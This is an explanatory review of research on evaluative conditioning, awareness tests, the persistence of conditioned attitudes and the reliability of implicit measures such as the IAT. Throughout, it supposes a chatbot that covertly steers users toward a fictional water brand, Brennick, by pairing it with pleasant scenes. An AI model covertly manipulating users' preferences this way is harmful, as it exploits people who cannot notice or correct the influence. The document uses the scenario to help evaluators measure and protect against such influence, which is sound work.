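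Schmidt, Wolkersdorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Unconscious cognition without post hoc selection artifacts*, argue that researchers should stop picking out "unaware" answers after the fact. In their own visual experiments, people who reported seeing nothing could still be good at telling the stimuli apart. They recommend looking for a change in procedure that lowers awareness while strengthening the effect. For example, the chatbot might space its mentions of Brennick further apart, so fewer users spot the pattern. If liking then rose by more than before, an imperfect awareness test could not easily explain the increase.

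### Awareness tests can also hide a real effect

In several experiments, people who misremembered whether a target had appeared with something pleasant or unpleasant preferred the targets that had appeared with unpleasant things, the reverse of the usual conditioning effect. Ingendahl, Woitzel and colleagues (2023), in *From Deviant Likes to Reversed Effects*, trace part of this to the assumption that everyone likes the same pictures. Suppose a researcher shows a brand name beside a puppy to someone who is afraid of dogs. She comes to dislike the brand and correctly remembers that it appeared with a picture she found unpleasant. Because the researcher has classed puppies as pleasant, he marks her answer wrong, counts her as unaware, and records her dislike of the brand as a reversed effect.

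To test this, they showed 100 participants invented brand names, such as Tabomer, beside mildly pleasant or unpleasant pictures. Overall, participants preferred the names shown with pleasant pictures by 0.20 SD. For pairings they were classed as unaware of, based on the memory question, the effect reversed, and they preferred the names shown with unpleasant pictures by 0.53 SD. But participants disagreed with the standard classification of nearly a third of the pictures, which had been chosen to be mild. When the researchers scored each answer against the participant's own view of the picture, the reversed effect shrank from −0.53 to −0.12 SD, which could be due to chance. The same correction changed the effect from −0.49 to −0.07 SD in a second experiment and from −0.55 to −0.28 SD in a third, where it was still reliably reversed.

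Ingendahl and colleagues suspect that guessing explains what remains. People who do not remember what the target was paired with may guess from how much they like it. Someone who likes the sound of Tabomer will guess that it appeared with something pleasant. If it appeared with something unpleasant, the researcher records a wrong answer and a high liking for the name, which looks like conditioning in reverse.

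These errors can cancel out a real effect. In simulations by Ingendahl and colleagues, disagreement over 5 to 10% of the pictures could be enough to do this when participants knew most of the pairings. Many earlier failures to find conditioning without awareness are therefore weaker evidence than they seem. But even the corrected scores showed no sign of a positive effect on unaware participants.

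Results also depend on what the researcher asks people to remember. In the chocolate experiment by Wang and colleagues, the conditioned students knew 91% of the time whether a food had appeared with pleasant or unpleasant photographs, but picked out the right photograph only 24% of the time. A researcher who asked only about the photographs would have classed many of these students as unaware.

### Targets that people can barely see

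Researchers can avoid relying on memory by preventing people from seeing the pairing properly. In *Subliminal influence on preferences*, Heycke, Aust and Stahl (2017) showed pictures of cars or cartoon characters for either a full second or 17 to 30 milliseconds (ms), with a pleasant or unpleasant sound. They shortened the pictures rather than the sounds because people may be able to tell that something is pleasant even from a very brief exposure.

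These are the effects on ratings. In the first and third experiments, they come from participants who rated the pictures before choosing between them.

| Experiment | Participants | Brief display | Effect, brief display | Effect, full second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | 17 ms | 0.12 SD | 0.47 SD |
| 2 | 37 | 20 ms | 0.06 SD | 0.66 SD |
| 2 | 37 | 30 ms | −0.04 SD | 0.66 SD |
| 3 | 125 | 20 ms | 0.24 SD | 0.59 SD |

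In the first two experiments, participants had to identify the picture after every trial, which might have interfered with a subtle effect. The third experiment, which was preregistered, instead used a task like Olson and Fazio's, in which participants pressed a key when a certain character appeared. Only this experiment showed any sign of an effect for brief pictures, with a Bayes factor of about 7, short of the 10 that the researchers had set as their standard. When they added back 12 participants whom they had excluded for knowing one of the characters very well, the Bayes factor fell to 1.4, which is almost no evidence either way. Those characters had appeared for a full second, so knowing them should not have affected ratings of the brief ones. When participants had to choose between two characters, the evidence clearly favoured no effect of the brief pairings.

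The brief pictures were not invisible either. When pictures were shown for 17 ms, participants picked the right car out of eight 21% of the time, compared with 12.5% by guessing. At 20 ms, they picked the right character out of four 45% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing. So even the small effect in the third experiment may have depended on what people saw.

A user can read every mention of Brennick in a chatbot's replies and still miss the pattern. Experiments in which people see the pairs while doing something else are therefore a closer comparison than experiments that flash the words. *A conditional judgment procedure for probing evaluative conditioning effects* (Stahl, Bena and colleagues, 2023) summarises this work as showing that conditioning is unlikely when a second task keeps people from taking in the pairs.

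### People who feel that they do not remember

In their own experiments, Stahl and colleagues tested whether conditioning appears when people judging something feel that they do not remember what it was paired with. Participants first saw unfamiliar faces (or, for some participants in one experiment, toy figures) beside pleasant or unpleasant photographs. Each face or figure then appeared with two sets of buttons. Participants who felt they remembered the kind of photograph used the upper set to report whether it was pleasant or unpleasant. Otherwise, they used the lower set to say whether they found the face or figure itself pleasant or unpleasant. A single answer therefore recorded both whether participants felt they remembered and whether they chose pleasant or unpleasant, with no delay between the two.

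When participants felt they remembered, they were right roughly 70 to 80% of the time. When they felt they did not remember, chance alone would make their opinion of the face match its partner 50% of the time. The actual rate was 53% in the first experiment, 41% in the second and 50% in the third. The first result was inconclusive, and the other two favoured no effect.

A variant of the task in the third experiment complicates this, because it let some participants say whether they remembered, had a gut feeling, or were guessing. Their ratings followed the partner when they reported a gut feeling, but not when they said they were guessing. A gut feeling might be a faint memory or the conditioned liking itself, and the task cannot distinguish the two. A similar task that measured ratings separately gave no clear result for gut feelings.

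Stahl and colleagues describe a 2012 study that found a small effect without memory. Hütter and others asked people to report what an item had been paired with if they remembered, and their own attitude to the item if they did not, then used a statistical model to separate the two. But later work suggests that such estimates depend on how sure people want to be before they say they remember. If cautious people answer "I don't remember" when they have a vague but correct idea, the model may count some of their knowledge as an effect without memory.

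Bar-Anan, De Houwer and Nosek, in *Evaluative conditioning and conscious knowledge of contingencies*, studied 1,161 people and found stronger conditioning among those who remembered the pairings more accurately and more confidently. This fits the view that awareness matters, but it is only a correlation, and people who came to like a target may have used that liking to infer what it had been paired with.

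### Patients who could not recall the pairings

People with severe memory problems offer a different test because they may forget a pairing within minutes. In *Evaluative Conditioning with Facial Stimuli in Dementia Patients*, Blessing, Zöllig and colleagues (2012) compared 15 patients with 14 healthy people of about the same age, 79 on average. Each participant ranked 12 faces by how much they liked them. A computer then showed three neutral faces ten times each, one followed by the participant's favourite face, one by the least liked face, and one by another neutral face.

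The patients' average rating of the neutral face shown with their favourite face rose from 4.93 to 6.63 on a scale from 1 to 9. Their rating of the neutral face shown with their least favourite fell from 5.07 to 4.00. But when they had to say which of three faces had followed each neutral one, they were right 24% of the time, less than the 33% expected from guessing.

This is the clearest case here of liking without recall, but the study has serious weaknesses. The healthy participants' ratings barely moved, so the procedure may not have produced ordinary conditioning at all. The effect in this group became reliable when the researchers excluded two people whose ratings had shifted strongly in the wrong direction, but they did so after seeing the data, so that result carries little weight. The memory test was also short. Each of the 15 patients answered three questions, and the 45 answers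 are consistent with a true accuracy of roughly 14 to 39%. That range rules out good memory of the pairings, but the patients may have remembered a little.

Even if the patients remembered nothing, they may have noticed the pairings at the time. Blessing and colleagues acknowledge this and call their result preliminary. Their earlier study shows that patients can forget the reasons that shaped an attitude and still keep the attitude, so forgetting does not show that there were no reasons. In that study, patients learned fictional biographies that gave the people in photographs good or bad traits. The patients' ratings of those people moved accordingly, although they later could not recall the biographies or recognise the photographs better than chance. The user who buys Brennick because it is low in salt, but has forgotten where she learned this, is in a similar position.

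### What to ask users of an AI system

Developers who want to claim that users did not notice a chatbot's steering need to measure noticing as close in time to the conversation as they can. A question during the chat draws attention to the pattern, but a question at the end misses users who noticed and then forgot. Developers could interrupt a few randomly chosen users and question the rest right after they rate the water. They should ask several questions, covering both the exact scene that appeared beside Brennick and the kind of thing it was, and whether the user found it pleasant, since some people hate beaches. The analysis should use the full range of answers instead of keeping only the users who seem not to have noticed.

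Laboratory studies have mostly failed to produce conditioning in healthy adults who did not notice the pairing. If an evaluation of a chatbot reported a strong effect on such users, evaluators would first need to check whether its awareness questions had missed people who did notice.

Users are more likely to have forgotten a pairing when researchers question them again several weeks later. Researchers should compare these answers with the ones users gave just after the conversation, to avoid mistaking forgetting for a failure to notice. The dementia study gives some evidence that a changed attitude can outlast memory of the pairing, but it is too small and uncertain to show how often this happens.

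Neither kind of question shows whether users know that the pairing affected them. This may be the most important thing to measure for protecting users, because someone who does not suspect an effect has no reason to correct for it. The chocolate experiment suggests that people can notice a pairing without suspecting that it influences them. The conditioned students were very good at saying which kind of photograph had appeared with each food, yet only five of the 102 students in the experiment guessed that the pictures were meant to influence them. This is only a hint, because guessing the purpose of a study is not the same as sensing an effect on oneself. It is also unclear whether people who knew about the effect could correct for it. *Evaluative Conditioning* lists how much control people have over the effect, once they have noticed the pairing, among the field's main open questions.

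No user can say for certain what she would have thought of Brennick without the chatbot, so researchers have to compare groups. They could ask users of the holiday chatbot how many points the conversation added to their rating, then compare the average answer with the difference in average ratings between the holiday and printer groups. If users estimate one point on average and the difference is six, they have underestimated the influence by five points, even if all of them can describe the pairing.

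## How long attitudes changed by pairing last

Researchers have three ways to test whether a conditioned attitude lasts. In *delayed measurement*, they wait days or weeks and ask people to rate the target again. In *extinction*, they repeatedly show the target without what it was paired with, then ask for another rating. In *counterconditioning*, they pair the target with something of the opposite value. For a user who has come to like Brennick, the first could mean hearing nothing about it for three weeks, the second seeing plain bottles of it on a supermarket shelf, and the third using an updated chatbot that mentions the water alongside flooded cellars and cancelled flights.

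An attitude that survives extinction may still fade within weeks. Extinction usually takes a few minutes, and someone who has just seen a triangle beside smiling faces still remembers the faces while she looks at the triangle alone. A month later she may have forgotten them. Liking can also last for months while a person never sees the target, then fade after a week of seeing it every day.

### Extinction and counterconditioning

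In *Once in Contact Always in Contact*, Baeyens, Crombez and colleagues (1988) tested extinction, meaning whether the effect of pairing fades when the pairing stops. First, 32 students rated photographs of faces from −100 to +100. Each student then saw neutral faces ten times each, followed by a face the student liked, one the student disliked or another neutral one. Afterwards, the students rated the faces shown before liked ones 30.5 points higher than those shown before disliked ones. The neutral faces then appeared alone, five or ten times each, and the gap hardly changed, at 29.1 points.

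People who have learned that a tone predicts an electric shock usually stop reacting to it after a few tones without a shock. Baeyens and colleagues argue that liking persists because it does not predict that the partner will appear, so the partner's absence does not contradict it. They also concede that students may simply have remembered and repeated their earlier ratings, since only 15 to 20 minutes separated the two.

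Later results are less absolute. The smaller effects that Hofmann and colleagues found after extinction were still substantial.

*The influence of extinction and counterconditioning procedures on operant evaluative conditioning* (Hughes, Mattavelli and colleagues, 2020) reports seven preregistered experiments with 1,071 people on more complicated kinds of learning. Participants learned which key to press for pictures of appetising food, pictures of disgusting food and two Chinese symbols. Pressing the right key for appetising food or for one of the symbols made the same invented brand name appear. Pressing the right key for disgusting food or for the other symbol made a second brand name appear. Participants came to prefer the brand name that followed appetising food, by 1.25 SD on average. They also preferred the symbol that led to that name, by 0.93 SD, although neither symbol had ever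 appeared with food. Key presses linked the brand names to the food, and the symbols were linked to it only because they led to the same brand names.

Some participants then went through a second phase designed to undo these preferences, while others went straight to the ratings. The table shows, in standard deviations (SD), how much stronger (+) or weaker (−) the preferences were in the groups that completed the second phase. An asterisk marks differences that chance would rarely produce.

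| Experiment | Second phase | Brand names, self-report | Symbols, self-report | Symbols, implicit measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Food no longer led to a name | +0.18 | +0.28 | −0.16 |
| 2 | Symbols no longer led to a name | +0.94* | +0.56* | +0.10 |
| 3 | Neither led to a name | −0.44* | −0.37 | −0.09 |
| 4 | Names and symbols appeared alone | −0.20 | +0.12 | −0.12 |
| 5 | Good and bad food changed places | −1.07* | −0.68* | −0.39 |
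| 6 | Symbols exchanged brand names | +0.46* | −0.18 | −0.18 |
| 7 | Neither led to a name | +0.10 | +0.22 | +0.15 |
| 7 | Symbols exchanged brand names | +0.31* | −0.35* | +0.12 |

In experiment 4, the closest to ordinary extinction, each name and symbol appeared alone 20 times, with no reliable effect on preferences. Across all the extinction procedures, the average change was 0.02 SD for brand names and 0.06 SD for symbols. The brand-name figure means little because the names in experiment 2 kept following food, which strengthened the preference.

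Counterconditioning worked best in experiment 5, where the name that had followed appetising food now followed disgusting food. Even there, only self-reports changed reliably. The fall on the implicit measure could be due to chance, and when asked which product they would pick in a supermarket, participants answered much as the comparison group did. Exchanging the symbols' brand names had a weaker effect. Over the three counterconditioning experiments, the preference for symbols fell by 0.20 SD, with a confidence interval from a fall of 0.41 to a rise of 0.01.

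Hughes and colleagues note that these procedures are not strictly extinction or counterconditioning, because most of them removed or rearranged a link between two patterns. They add that, with simple pairing, other researchers have cancelled or reversed a preference for an item by changing the value of what it was paired with. Each of their own sessions lasted only about half an hour, so the experiments show that new preferences can resist several attempts to undo them, but not whether those preferences would last a week.

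### Ratings after a day, a week or two months

To rule out remembered answers, Baeyens and colleagues retested 31 of their 32 students after two months. The gap between the two sets of faces was still 28.9 points. However, 8.4 points of that gap existed before the experiment, because when there were too few truly neutral faces, the experimenters had paired mildly liked ones with liked faces and mildly disliked ones with disliked faces. Subtracting the initial gap leaves an effect of 22.1 points just after the pairings and 20.5 two months later, so about 93% of the effect remained.

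The experimenters also paired the faces by resemblance rather than at random. A student might warm to a neutral face because it looks like one she already likes, and that resemblance would still be there two months later. This makes the 93% figure weaker evidence of lasting conditioning than it appears.

At the retest, the students were asked whether their opinion of each face had changed since their first rating. For faces that had appeared with liked ones, 76% of the answers were "no change", although ratings of those same faces had risen by 13 points on average. No student who reported a change attributed it to the pairings. The students may have forgotten their first ratings, but a user who has forgotten what she used to think of Brennick is just as unlikely to notice that her opinion has changed.

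In *The Persistence of Classically-Conditioned Brand Attitudes*, Grossman and Till (1998) paired an invented mouthwash brand with pleasant images. In one study, the same people rated the brand immediately, after one week and after three weeks. Repeated rating might itself make an attitude last, so a second study used separate groups, one rating the brand immediately and the other only after three weeks. Both studies supported the conclusion that the attitudes last.

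A larger set of results covers only one day. In *How People (Fail to) Control the Influence of Affective Stimuli on Attitudes* (2025), participants saw logos of drinking-water brands beside pleasant or unpleasant pictures. The first experiment told its 79 participants that some of the pictures gave correct information about the brands, so they should start liking the brands shown with pleasant ones. According to counts in the supplement, *Transparent Reporting and Explanation of Deviations from the Preregistrations*, participants judged 87% of the logos shown with pleasant pictures to be pleasant straight after the pairings, against 13% of those shown with unpleasant pictures. After 24 hours the figures were 76% and 21%. The gap had shrunk from 73 to 55 percentage points, leaving about 75% of the effect. In two further experiments with 160 people each, between about two-thirds and nine-tenths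 remained.

For other logos, participants were told that the pictures were misleading and that they should reverse them, liking the brands shown with unpleasant pictures. In the first experiment they did so, but only 60% of this reversed preference was left a day later. The reversed preference depended on remembering a correction as well as a picture. If corrections fade faster than pairings, a notice saying "Brennick paid for this mention" might protect users less over time. The evidence for this is weak, since the two preferences fell by similar amounts in percentage points (18 and 15). All these participants were also told to form an attitude, unlike chatbot users.

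*Ease of Retrieval in Evaluative Conditioning* (Ingendahl, Höhs and Pulm, 2025) reports that most current theories of conditioning require people to store a memory of the pairing, keep it and at least partly retrieve it when they judge the target. On these theories, forgetting the pairing should weaken the effect. Yet *On the Stability of Evaluative Conditioning Effects* (Förderer and Unkelbach, 2013) found that conditioned preferences stayed stable for a week, on direct and indirect measures, while memory for the pairings declined. The effect depended on whether people remembered that the partner was pleasant or unpleasant, not on whether they remembered which partner it was. A user could forget the terrace, the olives and the bread and still have a vague sense that Brennick goes with something nice.

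The psychologist Anthony Pratkanis notes that ordinary persuasive messages usually lose their effect over time. Conditioned liking may last longer, but these studies did not compare the two.

### Racial preferences that returned within days

The results are very different for attitudes that people already hold. In *Reducing Implicit Racial Preferences*, Lai, Skinner and colleagues (2016) tested nine short interventions, two of them based on evaluative conditioning, in two studies with 6,321 participants. Their implicit measure compares how fast people sort faces and words when white faces share a key with good words and when black faces do. All nine interventions immediately reduced the preference for white people on this measure. None of the effects lasted after a delay of several hours to several days, and no intervention changed self-reported preferences at any point.

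In the first study, 872 of 1,021 students returned, after 3.3 days on average. This study had only about a one in three chance of detecting a typical effect of a single intervention at the second session, so the second study, which had 5,295 participants from 17 universities, provides most of the evidence. In the first study, one university mistakenly sent out the links to both sessions at once, and 91 students took the "delayed" test within an hour. This should, if anything, have made effects more likely to appear at the second session.

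The immediate effects may never have been changes of attitude. In one intervention, participants read a vivid story in which a white man attacks them and a black man rescues them, and were told to keep the story in mind during the test. Their scores could have moved because they were thinking about the story. Lai and colleagues also report that only 22 of 585 earlier experiments on changing implicit measures looked beyond a single session. Nine of those found lasting change, seven did not, and six had mixed results.

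Such changes may not affect behaviour. *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (Forscher, Lai and colleagues, 2019) combined 492 studies with 87,418 participants. The procedures changed implicit measures, but often by less than 0.3 SD, and tests for bias suggested that even these effects could be overestimates. Self-reports changed less, and behaviour hardly at all. If shifts on implicit measures led people to act differently, they should account for whatever change in behaviour there was, but the meta-analysis found that they did not.

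Conditioned attitudes may still influence what people do. Most of the studies used brief procedures within one session, often with students, and in Neuroscience News' *Change the bias, change the behavior?*, Lai says that the existing studies cannot separate the possible explanations. But a developer who finds that a chatbot shifted an implicit measure has no grounds for assuming that users will buy more water. The developer would need to measure purchases separately, along with how long any change in them lasts.

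### Invented brands and familiar ones

Invented targets are easier to condition because people have no existing opinion of them. Shimp, Stuart and Engle (1991), in *A Program of Classical Conditioning Experiments Testing Variations in the Conditioned Stimulus*, ran 21 experiments with cola brands and found the strongest effects for unknown and moderately known brands.

Testing an unfamiliar brand can exaggerate how long attitudes last, as a rough model shows. Suppose that a person's liking for a brand is the average rating, from 0 to 100, of everything they have met alongside it. Ten holiday scenes rated 80 each would give a new brand of water a score of 80. If the person had already met a familiar brand 190 times, with an average rating of 50, the same ten scenes would raise its score only to 51.5. Ten unpleasant scenes rated 30 each would then lower the familiar brand to 50.5 and the new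 one to 55. On this model, an attitude to an invented brand lasts in the laboratory partly because nobody meets the brand again between sessions. Outside the laboratory, people also see rivals' advertisements, hear friends' opinions and read newspaper reports on plastic waste.

People probably don't compute a simple average, and how the pairing was done may also affect how long an attitude lasts. Sweldens, van Osselaer and Janiszewski (2010), in *Evaluative Conditioning Procedures and the Resilience of Conditioned Brand Attitudes*, found that when people's feelings about the item paired with a brand later changed, their liking for the brand held up better if it had passed directly to the brand than if it depended on remembering the link to that item.

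Delayed tests with invented brands therefore show that a conditioned preference can last for some time when little interferes with it. They can't be used to estimate how long a chatbot could shift a voter's opinion of a party she has known for years. The racial-preference studies come closer to that case, but they gave each intervention only once, whereas a chatbot in daily use can keep renewing its influence. How quickly the effect of one exposure fades then matters less than whether users continue to be exposed.

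### When some participants do not come back

Follow-up results can also mislead, depending on who returns. Suppose 200 people use the holiday chatbot, and each would otherwise have rated Brennick at 50. Straight afterwards, the chatbot has raised the ratings of 100 users to 62 and left the other 100 at 50, so the average effect is 6 points. Over the next three weeks, the affected users' ratings drop to 58, so the true average effect falls to 4 points.

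People who enjoyed the chatbot are more willing to take part again, so 90 of the affected users return but only 30 of the others. The average rating among those who return is (90 × 58 + 30 × 50) / 120, or 56. The researcher sees an effect of 6 points in both sessions and concludes that it hasn't faded, although it has shrunk by a third.

Comparing the same 120 people across both sessions reveals the error. Their average was 59 in the first session, so the effect on them fell from 9 points to 6. This comparison requires a first rating from everyone, which Grossman and Till's second study could not provide because it used separate groups. Researchers can get both safeguards by randomly choosing which users rate the water twice and which rate it only at the end.

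The check fails if people stay away because their liking has faded. Suppose that after three weeks half of the affected users still rate Brennick at 62, the other half have dropped to 54, and only the first half return. The returning users give the same ratings in both sessions, so the data show no decline. Researchers can then only calculate how much the missing people might change the result. In the earlier example, assuming that all 80 missing users had gone back to 50 gives an average effect of 6 × 120 / 200, or 3.6 points, slightly below the true figure of 4.

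Only one student dropped out of the study by Baeyens and colleagues, so dropout cannot explain its two-month result. Dropout is a greater concern in large online studies, including experiments with AI systems that followed up on manipulative cues after one week and on attitudes to social media after three weeks.

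## Whether implicit measures can detect hidden attitude change

If a user gives Brennick the same rating after three weeks with the holiday chatbot as she did before, her attitude may not have changed. But she may also like the water more and either prefer not to say so or not realise it. Implicit measures don't ask her what she thinks of the water, so they help somewhat when people are unwilling to say. However, there is little evidence that they reveal attitudes people do not know they have.

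### Three tasks from the participant's side

In the *Implicit Association Test* (IAT), a participant uses two keys to sort pictures and words as fast as she can. Suppose a researcher wants to compare Brennick with Tarnwell, another fictional water. The participant first practises sorting bottles, pressing the left key for Brennick and the right key for Tarnwell. Then she practises sorting words, pressing left for good ones such as "sunshine" and right for bad ones such as "cancer". Next, bottles and words alternate, so she presses the left key for both Brennick and good words. Finally, the two waters swap keys, and after some practice she sorts bottles and words together again, with Tarnwell and good words on the left. If she prefers Brennick, she should be faster when it shares a key with good words.

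*Best research practices for using the Implicit Association Test* (Greenwald, Brendl and colleagues, 2021) describes this as the standard procedure, with some extra rounds of combined sorting. The version Kurdi and Banaji used took 140 sorting decisions.

To score the test, researchers take the participant's average response time when Brennick shares a key with bad words and subtract her average when it shares a key with good words. They then divide by the standard deviation of all her response times, as *Perceived controllability of group membership does not moderate individuating information effects* explains. If the averages are 850 and 750 milliseconds (ms) and the standard deviation is 250 ms, her score is:

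(850 − 750) / 250 = 0.4

Dividing by her own standard deviation keeps people who are slow at everything from getting large scores for that reason alone. It also means that a score of 0.4 is not an effect of 0.4 SD, because the effects reported so far are divided by the standard deviation between people. Suppose users of the holiday chatbot average 0.40, users of the printer chatbot average 0.25, and the standard deviation of scores between people is 0.45. The effect of the holiday talk is then 0.15 / 0.45, or 0.33 SD.

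In *evaluative priming*, the task mentioned earlier, Brennick appears just before a word that the participant has to sort as good or bad. She might take 600 ms to sort good words and 640 ms to sort bad ones after seeing Brennick, but 620 ms for both after seeing Tarnwell. Sorting good words 40 ms faster after seeing Brennick suggests that she likes it. This task can give a score for one water by itself, whereas an IAT score only compares the two and so cannot show whether she has come to like Brennick more or Tarnwell less.

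In the *Affect Misattribution Procedure* (AMP), a picture of Brennick or Tarnwell appears briefly, followed by an unfamiliar symbol such as a Chinese character. The participant, who has been warned not to let the picture influence her, says whether the symbol is pleasant or unpleasant. If she calls 65% of the symbols pleasant after Brennick and 55% after Tarnwell, her score is 0.10, however quickly she answers. The procedure is meant to work because she mistakes her feeling about the water for a reaction to the symbol. Jones, Olson and Fazio propose the same kind of mistake as an explanation for conditioning itself.

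### How consistent the scores are and what they predict

*Reliability* is the share of the variation in a measure that reflects real differences between people rather than noise. Researchers estimate it mainly through internal consistency and retest reliability. Internal consistency is how well the parts of a measure agree within a single sitting. Retest reliability is the correlation between scores from two sittings.

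In *Implicit Social Cognition* (2020), Anthony Greenwald and Calvin Lai pooled reliability estimates from 331 samples and collected correlations with behaviour from earlier reviews. Greenwald had introduced the IAT with two colleagues in 1998.

| Task | Internal consistency | Retest reliability | Correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAT | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.27 (2009), 0.14 (2013), 0.10 (2018) |
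| Evaluative priming | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.28 (2012), priming tasks as a group |
| AMP | 0.81 | 0.52 | no separate figure |

The AMP's retest figure comes from only seven estimates, compared with 58 for the IAT.

Critics dispute the conclusions drawn from these numbers more than the numbers themselves. Corneille and Gawronski (2024) argue in *Self-reports are better measurement instruments than implicit measures* that asking people directly is usually better. In a passage Toffalini quotes in *Self-report è Meglio delle Misure Implicite?*, they write that only the IAT and the AMP meet the usual standards for internal consistency, and that the other tasks typically score around 0.50. Their criticism carries some weight in the field because, as Inzlicht points out in *The Great Implicit Bias Bamboozle*, Gawronski helped develop one of its leading theories, the associative-propositional model.

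The IAT's retest reliability is well below its internal consistency, so part of what it measures on one day is systematic but gone by the next sitting, perhaps a mood, a recent experience or a way of doing the task. The psychologist David Moreau objected to Corneille and Gawronski that stability matters only when researchers want to measure something stable. Corneille and Gawronski agree in *Reply to 'Temporal stability in measurements matters only for stable constructs'* (2025), but respond that self-reports can also measure passing states, and that they know of no evidence that implicit measures do this better. For the Brennick chatbot, low retest reliability is a smaller problem in a test taken straight after the conversation than in one meant to show that liking has lasted.

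The correlations with behaviour are small. The IAT's correlation of 0.10 means its scores account for about 1% of the variation in what people do, and priming's correlation of 0.28 means its scores account for about 8%. Greenwald and Lai warn against concluding that the IAT has become less predictive. Researchers may have been slower to publish failures at first, and the 2018 review covered only behaviour towards stigmatised groups.

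A mineral water may be an easier case, because some of the reviews found higher correlations for topics that people do not mind discussing, which usually include consumer products. The reviews found more consistently that an IAT agrees better with a rating or behaviour that compares the same two things. A researcher who tests Brennick against Tarnwell should therefore ask users to choose between the two, rather than only measure how much Brennick they drink.

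It is harder to establish whether an implicit score predicts anything that a direct question would miss. In *Invalid Claims about the Validity of Implicit Association Tests* (2020), on his blog Replication Index, the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack finds no support for the claim that IATs add enough to matter in practice. In a later post, *Is the Implicit Association Test Too Big To Fail?* (2025), he quotes a more hopeful reading of newer data, that implicit attitudes explain some behaviour that self-reports don't, but objects that the data give no strong evidence of two separate kinds of attitude. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because implicit scores can improve predictions by an amount that is statistically reliable but too small to be useful.

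An IAT score may predict behaviour well without causing it. Greenwald and Lai note that the same experiences might shape both a person's score and her behaviour, and that current evidence is not enough to distinguish this from a direct effect. If shared experiences explain the link, a chatbot could shift her score without changing what she buys. The meta-analysis by Forscher and colleagues also suggests that scores can change without a change in behaviour.

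### How noise shrinks an effect

Low reliability affects comparisons between groups as well as between individuals. In *Clarifying the reliability paradox*, Karvelis and Diaconescu (2025) quote several papers that wrongly suggest otherwise, and they derive how large the problem is.

Random noise pushes some users' scores up and others' down, so it leaves the expected difference between two groups unchanged. But it spreads the scores out. If people's true attitudes have a standard deviation of *s* and the noise has a standard deviation of *e*, the observed scores have a standard deviation of √(*s*² + *e*²). Reliability is *s*² / (*s*² + *e*²). An effect in standard deviations is the difference between the groups divided by the spread, so:

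observed effect = true effect × √reliability

In the earlier example, users of the holiday chatbot rated Brennick 6 points higher than users of the printer chatbot, and the ratings had a standard deviation of 20. If the ratings have a reliability of 0.50, half of their variance (200 of 400) is noise, and true attitudes have a standard deviation of √200, or about 14.1. The true effect is then 6 / 14.1, or 0.42 SD, but the researcher observes 6 / 20, or 0.30 SD, which is 0.42 × √0.50.

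Given the pooled retest reliabilities, a true effect of 0.40 SD would appear as about 0.28 SD on the IAT, 0.29 on the AMP and 0.20 on evaluative priming. These calculations treat all day-to-day change as noise. Internal consistency is the better basis for comparing the effect with how much people differ at that moment, and it gives 0.36 SD for the IAT.

Greenwald and colleagues consider a retest reliability of 0.50 adequate for comparing the average scores of experimental groups. This is compatible with the formula. *A standard for test reliability in group research* gives the same equation and points out that adding participants can compensate for the smaller observed effect. But a small experiment that finds no shift on an implicit measure is poor evidence that a chatbot had no influence.

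The pooled figures may not apply to an invented brand such as Brennick, because nobody has an opinion of it before the experiment. Krajcsi (2026), in *Reliability and statistical power*, explains that researchers often confuse the amount of error in a measure with reliability, which also depends on how much people differ. If everyone starts out equally neutral, even a very precise task will have reliability close to zero, though it could still detect a small rise in the average. Evaluators should therefore estimate reliability among people like those in their own experiment, and report the raw difference between the groups along with the standardised one.

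The formula also helps to interpret the chocolate experiment by Wang and colleagues, in which conditioning changed preferences by 1.28 SD on self-report but only 0.48 SD on the implicit measure. If the true effect was the same on both and the self-reports contained no noise, an implicit measure with a reliability of 0.50 would show an effect of about 0.91 SD. Its reliability would have to be about 0.14 for the effect to shrink to 0.48 SD. Noise alone therefore probably does not explain the gap, and some students may have exaggerated their answers to suit the researchers. Both effect estimates are imprecise, though, because the experiment had only 102 students.

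### Whether there is a separate attitude to find

Implicit measures can reveal a hidden attitude only if they detect something that self-reports miss. Schimmack reviewed the evidence for this in *The Implicit Association Test* (2021) and found little or none. His argument is about *discriminant validity*, the requirement that measures of two different things be statistically distinguishable. If people have implicit attitudes distinct from the ones they report, scores on several implicit tasks should correlate more strongly with one another than with self-reports.

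Two IATs often agree closely, but Schimmack thinks this is misleading. In *Willful Incompetence* (2025), also on Replication Index, he compares them to two thermometers left in direct sunlight. Their readings will match each other better than they match a thermometer in the shade, because the sun has distorted both in the same way. He applies the comparison to a recent dataset with four implicit tasks meant to measure racial bias. The two that were versions of the IAT seemed to be the best measures of what all four had in common, and Schimmack argues that this was partly because they shared a method. For example, someone who finds it hard to switch between sorting rules might get similar scores on both, whatever she thinks of the people in the pictures.

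Schimmack bases part of his case on data that Yoav Bar-Anan and Michelangelo Vianello had collected with many measures. They welcomed his reanalysis but argue in *Can the Implicit Association Test Measure Automatic Judgment?* that other choices about which measures to include and how to relate them lead to different conclusions. This is a serious problem for both sides, because the correlations do not determine which statistical model is right.

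One theory predicts that people's attitudes, identities and views of themselves fit together. For instance, a woman who identifies strongly as female and associates women with family should also associate herself with family. Greenwald and Lai describe a meta-analysis of 36 studies in which these predictions held more strongly and consistently when researchers used IATs than when they used self-reports. This suggests that IATs measure something meaningful, but it doesn't show that people are unable to report it.

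Evaluators of the Brennick chatbot can use an IAT without settling this dispute. Even if it measures the same attitude as a rating, it can serve as a second measurement with different weaknesses. In that case, a rise on the IAT would at most show a liking that users had kept to themselves or that the rating had missed, not a second, hidden liking separate from the one they report.

### "Implicit" describes the task

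Greenwald rejects the assumption, encouraged by the word "implicit", that these tasks measure unconscious attitudes. He and his colleagues recommend using "implicit" to mean "indirectly measured", which describes the procedure and leaves open whether participants know their own attitudes. De Houwer and others prefer to use it for automatic mental processes, and a process can be automatic without being unconscious. In *Implicit?*, Corneille and Hütter (2020) call the idea of implicitness "delusive" because the word has had so many meanings.

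In a 2014 study described by Greenwald and Lai, Hahn and others tested whether people can predict their own IAT results. They explained the IAT to participants, let them practise on unrelated versions, and asked them to predict their results on five tests comparing social groups. The predictions were accurate enough for Hahn's team to conclude that people have some conscious access to what the test measures. Greenwald and Lai accept that the accuracy was noteworthy but say that other explanations are hard to rule out. For instance, a participant might work out her likely score from what she knows about people like herself.

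Corneille and Gawronski go further, saying the evidence they reviewed shows that implicit measures do not capture unconscious attitudes. The critics and the IAT's inventor disagree less on this question than the public debate suggests, because neither side would accept a high IAT score as proof that a person is unaware of her attitude.

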